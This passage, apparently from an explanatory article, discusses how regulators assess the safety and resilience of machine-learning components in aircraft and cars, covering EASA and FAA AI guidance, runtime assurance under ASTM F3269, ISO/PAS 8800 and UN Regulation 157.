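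Bagchi and colleagues also point out that successful resilience attracts little attention. Japan's internet kept working through most of the 2011 earthquake because operators had installed backup lines and repaired damage quickly, but networks that keep working rarely make the news. Research papers tend to have the opposite bias, since methods that fail hardware tests are less likely to be published. The public record therefore contains many failures of deployed systems and many successes of experimental ones, which makes it hard to estimate how often either kind recovers.

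### What regulators accept as evidence

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's strictest requirements. For large airliners, regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that with tests would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and checked the system.

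Learned components fit poorly into this process because engineers cannot trace each line of a neural network back to a requirement. In an April 2024 DARPA video that TWZ quotes, the Test Pilot School's commandant said that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

Aviation regulators have been developing guidance and specifications for AI. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the model will work on new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI,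 which keeps changing in use, and plans to start with simpler, less critical applications.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. This is a sensible start, but it excludes systems that relearn their dynamics after damage. Neural-Fly is an intermediate case because only a few coefficients change in flight. A developer could argue that this is ordinary adaptive control with an unusual set of features, but EASA would still want evidence that the features suit a damaged aircraft.

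Another approach is runtime assurance, which ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. As in Simplex, the developer can concentrate the strongest evidence on the monitor and the recovery function. "Recovery" in this standard means returning the aircraft to safe behaviour, not necessarily completing its mission.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. It extends existing work on road-vehicle safety to AI components. Developers who follow it are expected to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Like EASA's guidance, it deals mainly with preventing harm.

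Older regulations for large airliners come closer to a resilience goal. They require "continued safe flight and landing" after specified failures of the flight controls, including some jams. This requirement specifies the function to keep and the perturbations it must survive, and it applies whether or not a component is learned. An airliner cannot safely stop in mid-air, so its designers have to preserve enough control to reach a runway.

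United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems that let a driver stop watching the road, and it relies on the car's ability to stop. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow to a halt with its hazard lights on, and it may not drive away again without manual input. A car that stops on a motorway and waits there has met the regulation, but it would fail any resilience goal that required it to resume the journey or clear the lane.
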